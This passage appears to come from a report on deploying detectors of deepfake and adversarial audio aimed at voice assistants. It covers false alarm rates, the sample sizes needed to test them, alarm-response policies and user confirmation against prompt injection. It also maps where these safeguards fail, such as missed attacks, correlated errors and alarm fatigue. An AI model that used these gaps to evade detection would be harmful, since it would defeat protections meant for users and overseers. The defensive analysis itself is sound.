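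Accents may cause fewer false alarms than poor recordings, at least for some detectors. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* checked a detector on genuine speech labelled by age, gender, ethnicity, region and first language, and found no sign of bias. The few clips it got wrong had much lower sound quality, so people with cheap microphones and noisy homes would get more false alarms than others. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists consumer microphones, telephones, noise and echoing rooms among the conditions that cause errors, and notes that systematic tests of them are scarce.

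Commercial systems also vary widely. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) compares products at their default thresholds on an independent leaderboard. Corsound AI flagged 1.0% of genuine speech and missed 23.1% of fakes, while Reality Defender flagged 53.7% and missed 3.6%. Even Corsound AI's rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million genuine clips. Neural Defend sells a competing product, so it had an interest in stressing its rivals' errors.

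CODA-OCC, which detects adversarial audio, also raised far more false alarms on YouTube clips than on audiobooks. A developer who tested it only on audiobooks would expect 26,000 false alarms per million clips but could get 199,000 on YouTube clips. Berisha and colleagues recommend choosing a separate threshold for each setting and adjusting it over time, which requires normal audio from each setting.

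### How much data an early detector needs

A developer who wants a very low false alarm rate has to test for it, and a simple formula shows how much audio that takes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who had performed a series of operations without a serious complication. Applied to a detector with a true false alarm rate of *r*, the chance that *n* normal clips set off no alarm is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

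$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs to test about 300,000 normal clips without an alarm. If one clip sets off the alarm, the developer needs about 474,000 clips in total. The worked example's target of 1 in 36,000 would require about 107,000 clips without an alarm.

The same rule applies to missed attacks. If a detector catches all of 30 attacks, its miss rate is probably below 10%. That is precise enough for most purposes, because raising detection from 90% to 100% would change the ratio of real to false alarms by only about a tenth. A developer can learn little about one kind of attack by testing another, but testing 30 attacks of each of ten kinds would still take only 300 attacks.

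Testing a detector therefore takes far more normal audio than attack audio. It also takes far more normal audio than building the detector does. MicGuard learned from 2,438 clips of normal speech, less than a hundredth of the number needed to show a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000.

These figures are minimums. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing systems that recognise people, also gives a "rule of 30", under which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, that would take about three million normal clips.

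The guide also warns that both rules assume independent samples, and that ten samples from each of 100 people provide less evidence than one from each of 1,000. MicGuard's test had 31,844 genuine clips from only 20 people. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a voice that always sets off the alarm. A test with 20 people would have a 98% chance of including no such person, yet these voices would cause about 1,000 false alarms per million clips if everyone used the service equally.

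A company with a working service can collect this evidence fairly easily by running the detector on real traffic and recording the alarms without acting on them. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a run of 300,000 clips would include about 30 attacks. A detector good enough to meet the target would raise only a few dozen alarms, so staff could check them all by hand. A company that hasn't launched its service has to recruit speakers or borrow recordings, and this audio may not resemble what its future users send.

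### What to do with an alarm

The target of one real alarm for each false one makes sense if every alarm leads to an investigation or a blocked request. More false alarms are acceptable if the response costs less. The worked example has 1,428 false alarms for each real one, so responding is worthwhile if stopping an attack saves more than 1,428 times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm means asking a user a needless question, which takes five cents' worth of time, stopping an attack must save more than about $71. If it means blocking a request at a cost of $5, stopping an attack must save more than about $7,100.

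*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when attackers are few, but that ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. An audio service could wait for several alarms from the same account before acting. If an attacker tries 20 versions of a jailbreak and an honest user sends 20 ordinary requests, the detector from the worked example has an 85% chance of raising at least four alarms on the attacker and a 0.7% chance of doing so on the honest user. Waiting for four alarms therefore raises the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate from 7 to about 115. These figures assume that each clip's result is independent, but a user with a bad microphone might set off the alarm every time.

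A second check on flagged clips multiplies the ratio of real to false alarms again. If another detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless clips, 25 real alarms and 400 false ones remain out of the original 40,024. This calculation also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. If loud music triggers false alarms in both detectors, and the second flags 20% of the harmless clips flagged by the first, about 8,000 false alarms remain.

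Human listeners are a weak second check on flagged clips. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners, who correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones. In a similar 2021 study, listeners were right about 72.7% of real clips, so people have become more likely to distrust genuine speech. At the 2026 rates, sending every flagged clip to a listener would only double the ratio of true to false alarms. Listeners would probably do even worse with a waveform attack designed to be inaudible.

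Asking the user to confirm an action can work much better, as long as the user isn't the attacker. Suppose honest users confirm 99% of the requests they made, and victims of a prompt injection refuse 90% of the actions they didn't ask for. The system would then block 25 attacks and 400 harmless requests, as with the independent second detector, but it would interrupt 40,024 requests. Users who see so many needless questions may start to approve everything without reading. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue that even perfect detection fails if people ignore the warning or get it too late. They propose measuring how many attacks a system stops before the victim acts, and how many honest interactions it lets through without unnecessary interruption.

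Raising alarms only before risky actions reduces the number of questions because attacks are more prevalent among the clips the detector checks. Suppose 10,000 of the million clips would trigger a payment, an email or something similar, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. Prevalence in this group is 0.8%, 80 times as high as before. The table combines the responses, using these invented figures and the listeners' measured accuracy. Each row shows what remains after the checks.

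| Response | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act on every alarm | 28 | 39,996 | 0.07% |
| A person listens to each flagged clip | 20 | 14,359 | 0.14% |
| An independent second detector | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| Alarms only before risky actions | 22 | 397 | 5.3% |
| Alarms only before risky actions, then user confirmation | 20 | 4 | 84% |

Despite the good results in the last row, the system stops only 20 of the 100 attacks, because the detector missed most of them and never checked those meant to produce a false or harmful answer. Without a detector, the assistant could ask for confirmation before all 10,000 risky actions. If users kept refusing 90% of the actions they hadn't asked for, that would stop 72 attacks. For rare and dangerous actions, always asking is probably better than relying on a weak detector.

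A strong detector makes the questions much rarer. With MicGuard's rates, the assistant would ask about 169 of the 10,000 risky actions and still stop about 72 attacks. Nearly half of the questions would concern a real attack, so users would have a good reason to read them. These results require the false alarm rate to stay near 0.9% for the service's actual users, in the rooms where they use it.
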